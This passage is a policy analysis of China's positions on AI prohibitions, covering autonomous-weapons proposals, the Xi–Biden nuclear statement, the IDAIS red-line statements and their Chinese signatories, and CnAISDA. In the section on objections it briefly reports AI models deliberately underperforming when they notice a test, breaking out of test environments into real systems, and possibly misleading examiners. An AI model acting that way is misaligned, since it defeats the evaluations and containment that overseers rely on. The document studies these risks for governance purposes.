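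China's proposal would allow an army to keep some drones that search an area on their own and attack any tank they recognise. Such a drone is lethal and autonomous, but it lacks the third feature if its operator can call it back, the fourth because it attacks only tanks, and the fifth if its software stays the same during the flight.

There seems to be little reason to build a weapon with all five features. It would kill regardless of target, so it could attack the soldiers who launched it, and they couldn't stop it. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the test excludes a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing, and that some of these could still fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. He also expects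 it to be harder to hold a commander responsible when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous.

The wording could make the ban even narrower. China wrote that the characteristics of an unacceptable system "should include but not limited to" the five, so negotiators could add a sixth that a weapon must have to be banned.

China asked states to sort weapons into two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, but its definitions also leave some weapons in neither. If the army's drone has no radio link and nobody can recall it after launch, it isn't acceptable, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. But it isn't unacceptable either, because it still attacks only tanks and doesn't learn.

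Seven European countries proposed a simpler test at the same session, which would outlaw lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Under that test, the drone would be banned if it were completely outside human control, regardless of its choice of targets, although its owners might argue that the decision to launch it was sufficient control.

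China favours a narrow ban, arguing that autonomy in some parts of a weapon's operation doesn't necessarily make the weapon indiscriminate, so a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences. A narrow ban might also attract the countries with the most advanced weapons, whose participation matters most. But in 2022 Russia was refusing any new rules, so even a narrow ban had no clear route to adoption.

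The proposal is clear about the type of weapon and fairly clear about the threshold, though China asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. The treaty would bind the states that joined it. The working paper doesn't propose inspections or a penalty for a breach.

### China's position since 2022

China still supports a treaty in principle. In October 2025 its delegation told a UN General Assembly committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and that states should first agree on what these weapons are and which of them to regulate (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them could prevent these conditions from being met.

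A few days later, 156 states voted for a resolution on completing the elements of a possible treaty. Mako reports that China abstained and that the United States and Russia voted against. He found the five-feature test unchanged in China's contributions through 2025. But China's working paper on the convention, submitted that November (China 2025), mentions neither the features nor a ban. In it, China supports the experts' discussions and asks for substantive progress as soon as possible.

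The defence ministry used broader language in March 2026. Its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control and warned against giving algorithms the power to decide life and death, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out many weapons that the 2022 test allows. But Jiang did not propose a rule, and he had a reason to sound strict. He was answering a question about reports that the US military had demanded that American companies allow it unrestricted use of their AI.

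The expert group finished its three years of work in September 2026 by adopting a report by consensus, as the chair of a later United Nations meeting noted. The July draft had contained prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34, including one on using lethal autonomous weapons in certain circumstances, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) specifically supported. Just before the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate was still discussing obligations worded with "must" in three of those paragraphs, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

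In the same transcript, the chair explains which weapons the report covers. Coverage depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon is covered if soldiers give it a class of targets and it selects which of them to attack without human input. The tank-hunting drone would therefore probably be covered, although it is well outside China's unacceptable class. The report doesn't necessarily prohibit such a drone, but counts it among the weapons that need rules.

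China could have blocked the report but did not, which is some evidence that it can accept written prohibitions covering a wider range of subjects than its own. It did not take on a new obligation, however. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal duties, and China could interpret it the same way.

In November 2026 the convention's members agreed only to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they left open whether any future measures would be binding, and attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. China's support for a treaty has therefore not yet required it to give anything up. China has also been cautious about political commitments. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*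 reports that China and the United States stayed out of a declaration on the responsible use of AI by armed forces.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

At their November 2024 meeting in Lima, Xi and Biden "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's summary. Beijing also acknowledged an understanding on AI and nuclear weapons. The agreement was in effect a prohibition, though the two leaders did not call it one and Xi kept it separate from his four red lines.

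Paraphrases can make the commitment sound broader than it is. MIRI's paraphrase, for example, covers any AI control of nuclear weapons, but the White House's wording covers only the decision to use them. Under that wording, an AI system could still analyse radar data, recommend targets or steer a missile after launch, as long as a person decided to launch it.

The statement doesn't specify how much time or independent information a leader must have for a decision to count as human. For example, an early-warning system might report incoming missiles, recommend one response and leave a president six minutes to choose. If the president gives the order, a human has formally made the decision. But if the president had no time to question the warning, the software's output largely determined that decision.

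The statement is only political, so no court or inspector can enforce it. Biden left office two months later, and a successor can stop honouring such a statement without formally withdrawing. The statement also doesn't cover Russia or any other nuclear power. Checking compliance would be difficult even with a treaty, because governments are unlikely to show a rival the software in their nuclear command systems.

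Even so, this is the clearest case of China accepting a limit on AI together with the United States, because the statement names both countries and specifies the conduct. Jiang's demand in March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems stay under human control is consistent with the statement, although Xinhua's report of his remarks does not mention nuclear weapons.

The limit was probably easy to accept. A leader who let a machine make the launch decision would lose personal authority over the country's most destructive weapons, so both men had reason to refuse with or without an agreement. The agreement still has some value, because each government has told the other what it intends and would be embarrassed to reverse course openly.

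### Prohibitions with and without the word

| | Generative AI rules | 2022 weapons proposal | Lima nuclear statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Generating banned content; collecting unneeded personal data | Weapons with all five features | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons |
| Threshold | Regulators judge each case | All five features at once | Unstated |
| Whom it binds | Providers and users in China | States that join a future treaty | China and the United States, politically |
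| Breach | Fines, suspension or prosecution | Unstated | Unstated |
| "Red line" in the text | No | No | No |

A search for "red line" would find Li Mingzheng's remarks at Wuzhen, which do not identify a forbidden act, and would miss all three prohibitions in the table. The term is therefore a poor guide to whether China accepts a limit. Readers cannot infer that Beijing rejects international bans because the term is absent from the Initiative or the Action Plan, or that Beijing wants one because a justice official used it.

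China's record on other weapons also suggests that it does not object to prohibitions in general. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons and provides for inspections. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the November 2025 white paper on arms control carried by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Beijing is therefore willing to let foreign inspectors into Chinese factories under a treaty that also applies to other countries. In the same white paper, China calls for a binding protocol with effective verification for the Biological Weapons Convention.

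China has not offered anything comparable for AI. The only AI prohibitions with penalties are domestic, and they mostly concern what a service produces and how it handles data. The weapons proposal and the nuclear statement concern military use. None of these would stop a company from training a model that could copy itself to other computers or help design its own successor.

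## The red lines that Chinese scientists have signed

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and other scientists signed five red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024. The first bans AI that can copy itself without human approval.

Chinese scientists signed at least five more statements on limits to AI over about the next two years. Three came out of IDAIS, the dialogues that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped to found, and two from Western campaigns. The demands changed over time, and the latest of the six statements does not contain the term "red line".

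IDAIS began with a more general appeal in October 2023. Tsinghua AIR lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang and Zeng Yi among those who signed it. The signatories warned of unacceptable risks from uncontrolled AI development and said governments, especially those leading in AI, had a responsibility to curb reckless competition.

### The Beijing list

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, which the signatories called a non-exhaustive list:

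- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not be capable of copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: a system must not "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
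- Cyberattacks: a system must not be capable of carrying out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do. A model could breach them while unused on a laboratory's servers, so the developer would have to test for these abilities before release. A system breaches the line on power seeking only by taking action.

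The word "assistance" makes the replication line very strict. Read literally, the line would forbid a laboratory's model that could design and train its own successor unaided, even if the managers had approved the project, because the model would not have needed their help.

The signatories asked each government to immediately require registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, but did not specify the thresholds. Officials would then know about the most advanced AI in their territory and could stop a dangerous model from spreading. National regulators would adopt requirements that matched across borders, and an international audit would check them. A country whose rules fell short could lose access to global markets.

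Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The Beijing statement is therefore fairly clear about what conduct the lines prohibit, whom they bind and what follows a breach. Like the official texts, it is weak on the threshold, because somebody still has to decide what counts as "unduly", "substantially" or "serious".

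### Venice and the point at which a developer must stop

The group met again in Venice in September 2024. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an account published by the research group FAR.AI, describes the meeting as focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets out when a developer should have to stop and prove that a model is safe. The developer should have to do so when the model reaches an early-warning threshold, a level of capability which indicates that it may cross a red line or come close to one. The statement adds no red lines to the list of five.

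If a new model did unexpectedly well on a test of pathogen design but scored below the early-warning threshold, limited testing would be enough. Above the threshold, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the model's design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks could shut the model down if somebody ran it in a setting that the safety case didn't cover.

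TC260's five risk grades lack this kind of stopping point, although the signatories left the actual levels to later scientific work. They also wanted an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions, including model registration. In the longer term, they wanted states to prevent the development of any model that could pose a global catastrophic risk.

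Their ideas for checking compliance went further than the audit they had proposed in Beijing. They asked for research into methods that would let one state verify another's claims, such as audit trails in software and mechanisms built into AI chips.

The official Chinese translation is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). It contains 红线 ("red line") several times but never 底线 ("bottom line"). According to the translation, developers must show that their systems will not cross red lines (不会逾越红线), such as those defined in the Beijing consensus. The scientists' choice of "red line" is therefore not an effect of translation into English.

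The Chinese version is looser than the English elsewhere. The English summary of the proposals requires a safety case before a developer deploys a model above the threshold, but the Chinese summary leaves out the timing. The translators also rendered "safety case" as 安全报告 ("safety report") four times, which sounds more like a routine document than a proof of safety. They did keep the rule that governments could require expert approval before further training or release.

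### Shanghai and "verifiable" red lines

At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some AI systems already show the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that earlier IDAIS statements had treated such risks as mostly in the future.

The organiser's website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, summarises the three demands. Developers should have to test their advanced models rigorously and monitor them before and after release. Countries should establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should also develop systems that are safe by design.

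Verification was a research programme in Venice but became part of the description of the red lines in Shanghai, which implies that a red line is inadequate if nobody can check whether it has been crossed.

Concordia AI calls these red lines "behavioral". On that reading, a model that could copy itself but never tried would be allowed, whereas the Beijing wording would forbid it. Restricting behaviour would let developers build more capable systems, but inspectors would have to judge what a model was likely to do as well as what it could do.

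The Chinese title of the statement is 确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制，以保障人类福祉, roughly "Ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems to safeguard human wellbeing". The words 人类控制 ("human control") also appear in the state's own formula, so any Chinese official could have approved the title under which the scientists asked for red lines.

### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a much larger group urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make sure the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support this *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which is managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society.

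The call's organisers define a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The call does not prohibit anything, and the organisers do not endorse a particular list of red lines. They want scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions together.

Their examples of red lines for the use of AI include letting a system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, killing people without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and generating child sexual abuse material. Their examples for AI behaviour include helping to develop weapons of mass destruction and being impossible to shut down immediately if people lose meaningful control of the system.

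The example on self-replication is credited to Chinese and US scientists, but it is weaker than the Beijing line. It covers systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without human authorisation, and it omits the requirement for human assistance. The laboratory whose model designed its own successor could now argue that its managers' approval was enough.

The organisers add that their explanations may not reflect every signatory's views. Yao and Xue Lan signed the short text, so they may not have endorsed the example on mass surveillance.

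For enforcement, the organisers propose a treaty, national regulators with powers to license and penalise, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. By the end of 2026, they hoped for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. This timetable is less ambitious than the call, since either step would fall well short of an operational agreement with enforcement. For the first six months, they report workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from over twenty.

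### A prohibition on superintelligence

The broadest prohibition came a month later, on 22 October 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

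Unlike the Beijing red lines, this prohibition concerns general ability, so a developer could breach it with a system that had never deceived anyone or attacked anything. The institute has published two definitions of superintelligence, which set different thresholds. The introduction to the statement describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the press release (Hardin, 2026), lowers this to "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat every human at law, medicine and programming but not at running a company might count as superintelligence under the press release's definition but not under the statement's.

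The text does not specify who should impose the ban, how anyone would detect a violation, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said in Hardin's release that it was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A commentary, *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, defends the lack of detail. It interprets the statement to mean that nobody should be allowed to take a step with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, and argues that people can establish that they agree on this before they settle on a policy. That is a fair defence of a petition, but governments do not yet have a specific proposal to negotiate over.

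### London, without the words

The fifth IDAIS meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, was about people who use AI to attack others. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the official Chinese and English texts. The Chinese text contains neither 红线 ("red line") nor 底线 ("bottom line").

The key word is 阈值 ("threshold"). Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its developer would have to delay the release. The signatories wanted a legal compact (法律契约) to require this because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. The delay, which need not be permanent, would give defenders time to fix weaknesses in their software. It matters most when developers publish a model's weights (the files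 that make up the trained model), because nobody can recall them afterwards.

For biology, the signatories proposed levels of oversight like those for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Authorities would get early access to the riskiest systems so that developers would not make the most important judgements alone. The signatories also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

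They gave the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate, and said both governments would need their own capacity to evaluate models for cyberattack and biological capabilities. No previous IDAIS statement on red lines had been as specific about what each of these governments should test at home.

The London text is narrower than the earlier ones because the signatories thought the danger was close. They expected that within a year people with very few resources would have some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states, and they considered some damage likely. Banning a capability does little once released models have it, so delays and access controls were a sensible next demand. Loss of control appears only as one of the longer-term risks. This change of subject may explain the absence of red lines just as well as a loss of faith in them would.

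The two versions also differ on the stakes. The English version refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese refers to hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命). The scientists' translators are therefore no more reliable than the state's.

| Statement | What it would forbid | Threshold | Who must act | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
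| Beijing, March 2024 | Five named abilities and behaviours | Words such as "serious"; no figures | Governments and developers | International audit; proof from developers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Crossing the Beijing lines | Early-warning levels, not yet set | Governments and developers | Safety cases and independent audits |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Actions AI must never take | For countries to agree | Governments and developers | Testing, with an international body for verification |
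| Global Call, September 2025 | For countries to agree by the end of 2026 | For countries to agree | Governments | National audits and an international inspectorate |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | Unstated | Unstated |
| London, April 2026 | Releasing certain models before testing | Capability levels, not yet set | Governments, especially the US and China, and developers | National testing |

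### Who signed what

Yao is the only Chinese scientist with a confirmed signature on all six. The table covers the people who signed most often, plus Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu. A dash means that the published names do not confirm a signature, not that the person refused to sign.

| | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai | Global Call | Superintelligence | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
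| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xue Lan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Fu Ying | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Zhang Peng | Yes | – | – | – | Probably | – |

The evidence of who signed is best for Beijing and Venice, where *International Dialogues on AI Safety* marks each signatory by name. For Shanghai, the same page marks only Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed, also lists Yao, Xue Lan and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun, as signatories. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council.

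The Future of Life Institute lists Yao and "Peng Zhang" as signatories of the superintelligence statement. It describes Zhang as an AI company executive, and he is presumably Zhipu's chief executive. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Zhang Ya-Qin also signed. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories of the London declaration.

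Some of the Chinese scientists had signed Western statements before the Beijing meeting. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. MIRI reports that Zeng also signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 signatories in Beijing, and the organiser's page lists 13 from Chinese institutions and companies. They include Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, and Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan of the Beijing Academy of AI, which helped host the meeting. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed in Venice. Zhipu, under its newer name Z.ai, later supported the Global Call, as did the Beijing Academy of AI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

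The organiser's list for the first three meetings includes nobody from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei or DeepSeek. These companies would have to comply with any red line, so their absence matters more than another professor's would.

Two prominent scientists who have warned about AI, Zhou Bowen and Zheng Nanning, are missing from the published IDAIS names. Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published its own red lines. He attended the Shanghai dialogue, but neither the organiser nor Concordia lists him as a signatory. Zheng told the World AI Conference in July 2025 that an AI in charge of its own training could exceed what humans can predict and control, which is close to the reason for the Beijing line on self-improvement. Either man could still have signed the Global Call, because its main page displays only some of its names.

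MIRI records that in April 2026 Zeng told a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. He may well agree with the superintelligence statement, but public remarks do not count as signing it.

### Objections to the lists

The most common complaint is that the statements are vague. Futurism called the Venice statement relatively vague about what the risks are and how they might arise. The Beijing list is more specific about dangers, but a regulator could not apply it as written. For example, a chatbot that explains a published chemistry paper slightly increases someone's ability to make a weapon, and the word "substantially" does not specify how large an increase would cross the red line.

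The drafters accepted that this work still had to be done. In Beijing they asked for methods to make the lines operational before there was a serious risk of anyone crossing them, and in Venice they added the early-warning thresholds. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* point out that companies have already written thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, requires the company to halt further development above a critical level of cyberattack capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Governments could start by harmonising such rules. But two years after Beijing, the London signatories were still asking governments to set thresholds, so this approach has not yet produced a numerical limit.

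Testing is a harder problem, especially for deception. A model that can mislead examiners might pass a test for deception by misleading them. In Framework 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports of models that noticed a test and deliberately did worse, which show that the problem arises in practice.

The Venice signatories conceded that tests give only a coarse understanding of a model, so they asked for safety cases. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would still need evidence about what the model does when it isn't being watched. Some of the lines are easier to test. According to Concordia AI, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory examined 18 leading models for signs of crossing red lines or early-warning indicators in areas including cyberattacks, biological risks and self-replication.

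In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that scientists can work out which capabilities to test and how to check them without exposing trade secrets. But Dong considers it naive to expect verification to remove politics, and lists where to draw red lines among the questions that remain political.

The organisers of the Global Call answer doubts about feasibility with precedents from the Cold War and after. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a strong one, since its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which is weaker support because countries agreed to it without a verification system, something China is still asking for.

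The most damaging objection is that AI has already reached some of the lines. Framework 3.0 describes models that broke out of a test environment and intruded into real systems. They crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks if they could have caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" on their own. The London signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, so it is hard to argue that AI still lacks that ability. The Global Call's organisers cite a forecast that AI could copy itself and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

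The drafters answer that this makes agreement more urgent. The London signatories treat the trouble in cybersecurity as a warning about biology and loss of control, and want it to become normal practice to prepare before a capability appears. For cyberattacks, the remaining remedy is weaker than the one they proposed in Beijing. A rule could still keep the next model from wide release until defenders had prepared, but it could not prevent an ability that existing models already have.

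Zeng signed the Beijing list and supports the Global Call, but he has a different reservation. In slides titled *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he proposes moving from preventing risk to "optimizing symbiosis" between humans and AI, and seems to regard prevention as the passive approach. He asks what people should do about an AI that can evolve by itself and learns to exploit human limitations. A list of forbidden acts would be a poor defence against such a system if it could find harmful acts that nobody had thought to include.

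## How the signatories and their institutions are tied to the state

The term "government-linked" covers Chinese signatories in very different positions. A serving minister can commit a ministry, while a member of an advisory committee can only make recommendations to one. The head of a state-funded laboratory can spend public money studying a danger that the government has no policy on. Someone who represents China abroad presumably has permission to attend a meeting, but not necessarily to agree to anything there. A retired official may know what former colleagues think but no longer makes decisions for them.

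None of the five best-known signatories seems to currently hold an office with the power to make AI policy. The table also includes Zhou Bowen, who is not a confirmed signatory, because his laboratory has written its own red lines.

| | Main tie to the state | Posts | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Retired official | Former vice foreign minister; head of Tsinghua CISS | June 2025 |
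| Xue Lan | Official adviser | Adviser to the State Council; former chair of a science ministry committee | June 2025 |
| Zeng Yi | Official adviser; head of a Beijing city institute | Member of the same committee; director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | March 2025; November 2026 |
| Andrew Yao | Represents China abroad through CnAISDA | Dean of Tsinghua's AI school | July 2026 |
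| Zhang Ya-Qin | Works at a state university | Founding dean of Tsinghua AIR | November 2026 |
| Zhou Bowen | Head of a state-backed laboratory | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2024 |

### A retired diplomat and two advisers

Fu Ying held the highest office of the five. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes her as one of the highest-ranking women in the Foreign Ministry's history. She knows the ministry well, and her signatures on three IDAIS statements suggest that she saw little danger in endorsing red lines in public.

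They don't commit the ministry, and Fu doesn't share all her co-signatories' views. In a February 2025 newspaper article, she defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that publishing the most powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. On that subject she was closer to the Initiative, which encourages open source, than to Bengio.

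Xue Lan's advisory work is easier to trace in official language. He chaired the expert committee that issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* in 2021. Singer and colleagues describe the committee as an advisory body for the Ministry of Science and Technology. The Norms call for bottom-line thinking and contain the human control formula, which reappeared in the Initiative two years later. Xue's committee therefore used the state's preferred vocabulary before he signed statements on red lines with foreign scientists.

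His record suggests that an expert can choose different words for different occasions, and that he doesn't regard human control and red lines as rival ideas. But the committee's wording was not necessarily his own, and the order of the documents doesn't prove that the Initiative's drafters copied the formula from the Norms. A seat on such a committee shows that a ministry wants an expert's advice, but not which parts it accepts.

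Zeng Yi was a member of the same committee as of March 2025. He has also served on a UN advisory body on AI and briefed the Security Council, where China's ambassador states the country's position. The institute he directs belongs to the city of Beijing, so "Beijing" in its name refers to the city, not the national government.

His academic post has apparently changed. In February 2026, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for risks from advanced AI, listed him at both the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing institute. By November, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) listed him at Renmin University and the Beijing institute, so older descriptions of him as an academy scientist may be out of date.

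Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the programme that produced the November report, for the organisation that holds the annual forum in Wuzhen. Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin contributed to the report, as did staff from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. Those three companies do not appear on the published IDAIS lists.

For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the paper recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance, and ensuring that people can take over a system or shut it down. The executive summary does not contain the term "red line". It ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and describes the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as not understood well enough.

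This version is milder than the Beijing list that Zeng and Xue signed in 2024, although its demand for thresholds and a way to shut systems down is similar. Companies and a Chinese-led organisation may have found it easier to accept. But some contributors only commented on the text, so they may not have agreed with all of it. The World Internet Conference also says the report does not represent the position of any person, institution or country.

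### Deans and laboratory directors

Andrew Yao is tied to the state mostly through his prestige. He runs Tsinghua's AI school and its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which trains some of China's best computer scientists. In 2024, a few months after Yao signed the Beijing red lines, Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work.

Singer and colleagues mention no endorsement of red lines in their account of the letter, so it is poor evidence that Xi agreed with the red lines. It does suggest that signing them had not damaged Yao's standing. That July, Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He has since kept his posts at a university where the Party has a large say in who leads and what people study. The authorities evidently tolerate his warnings, and may find it useful to have a respected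 scientist deliver them.

The evidence of an official tie is weakest for Zhang Ya-Qin. Concordia AI introduced him at a 2024 forum as a former president of the technology company Baidu. He was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that Bengio leads. Neither role is a Chinese government appointment, and being a professor at Tsinghua does not make him a government spokesman.

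Laboratory directors have more practical influence because they control staff and computers. The government-backed Beijing Academy of AI helped host the 2024 meeting on red lines, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Zhou directs, has gone further by testing models against red lines. This work shows that the state allows its institutions to take the subject seriously. But a government can fund research for years without adopting its conclusions, so the funding is weak evidence about policy.

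### How China got a counterpart to the AI safety institutes

CnAISDA, a network of institutions, combines several of these ties. Singer and colleagues trace it to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which China attended and where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Some Chinese experts then wanted an equivalent, and several of them welcomed the idea when the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised it at a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI in June 2024.

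The following month, the Party's Central Committee called for an AI safety supervision and regulation system. It did not specify which risks the system should address or promise a new institute, but institutions in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to serve as one. That November, ten members of an international network of safety institutes, which did not include China, met in San Francisco.

CnAISDA debuted publicly in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the next AI summit. Xue chaired the event and presented the association as a way to implement the Initiative. *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the organisers' account from the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads, describes CnAISDA as established with the government's support and as representing the Chinese side in dialogue with safety institutes abroad.

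It has eight member institutions:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of AI
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an influential technical think tank
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology

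Zeng's Beijing institute is not a member, although the association's website listed him among the experts. The most surprising choice is the industry ministry's centre, which had little to do with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development.

The association's name also reflects the two aims. "Development" comes before "safety" in the Chinese name and after it in the English one. In Chinese it is called a research network (研究网络), which describes it better than "association".

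### What CnAISDA can do

CnAISDA is mainly a diplomatic contact point. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found no clear sign that it was a government office, though some of its members are under ministries. According to Singer and colleagues' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission later confirmed that it had government backing. This does not establish who gives CnAISDA instructions or who receives its advice.

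In 2025 CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The British institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA doesn't test models itself. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory do, but they don't need the association's permission, and it cannot force a company to submit a model to them.

Its most relevant publication is the six-point initiative it presented in Paris. The third point calls for scientists and governments to build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines (在风险和红线方面进一步建立科学共识). *Hongxian* ("red line") appears in neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan, but a government-backed body that says it represents China used the word about AI to a foreign audience.

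The sentence is still only a request for consensus and does not identify a forbidden act. A document from a side event commits Beijing to much less than a statement by a minister would. The Chinese version is also weaker than the English. In English, CnAISDA wants to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while in Chinese it wants to give early warning (进行预警) of such systems, with no mention of thresholds. A regulator could give early warning by publishing an alert, without first deciding how dangerous a model has to be.

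CnAISDA wants the international community to know about the most advanced systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. Governments would need to learn what laboratories are building, which is one reason the Beijing signatories wanted registration. CnAISDA did not propose a way to do this.

In December 2024 an industry alliance published safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. CnAISDA reissued a slightly expanded version at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with a little more emphasis on preventing the most serious risks. DeepSeek did not sign it. There is reason for caution about these commitments, since AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese developers that had signed similar international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them.

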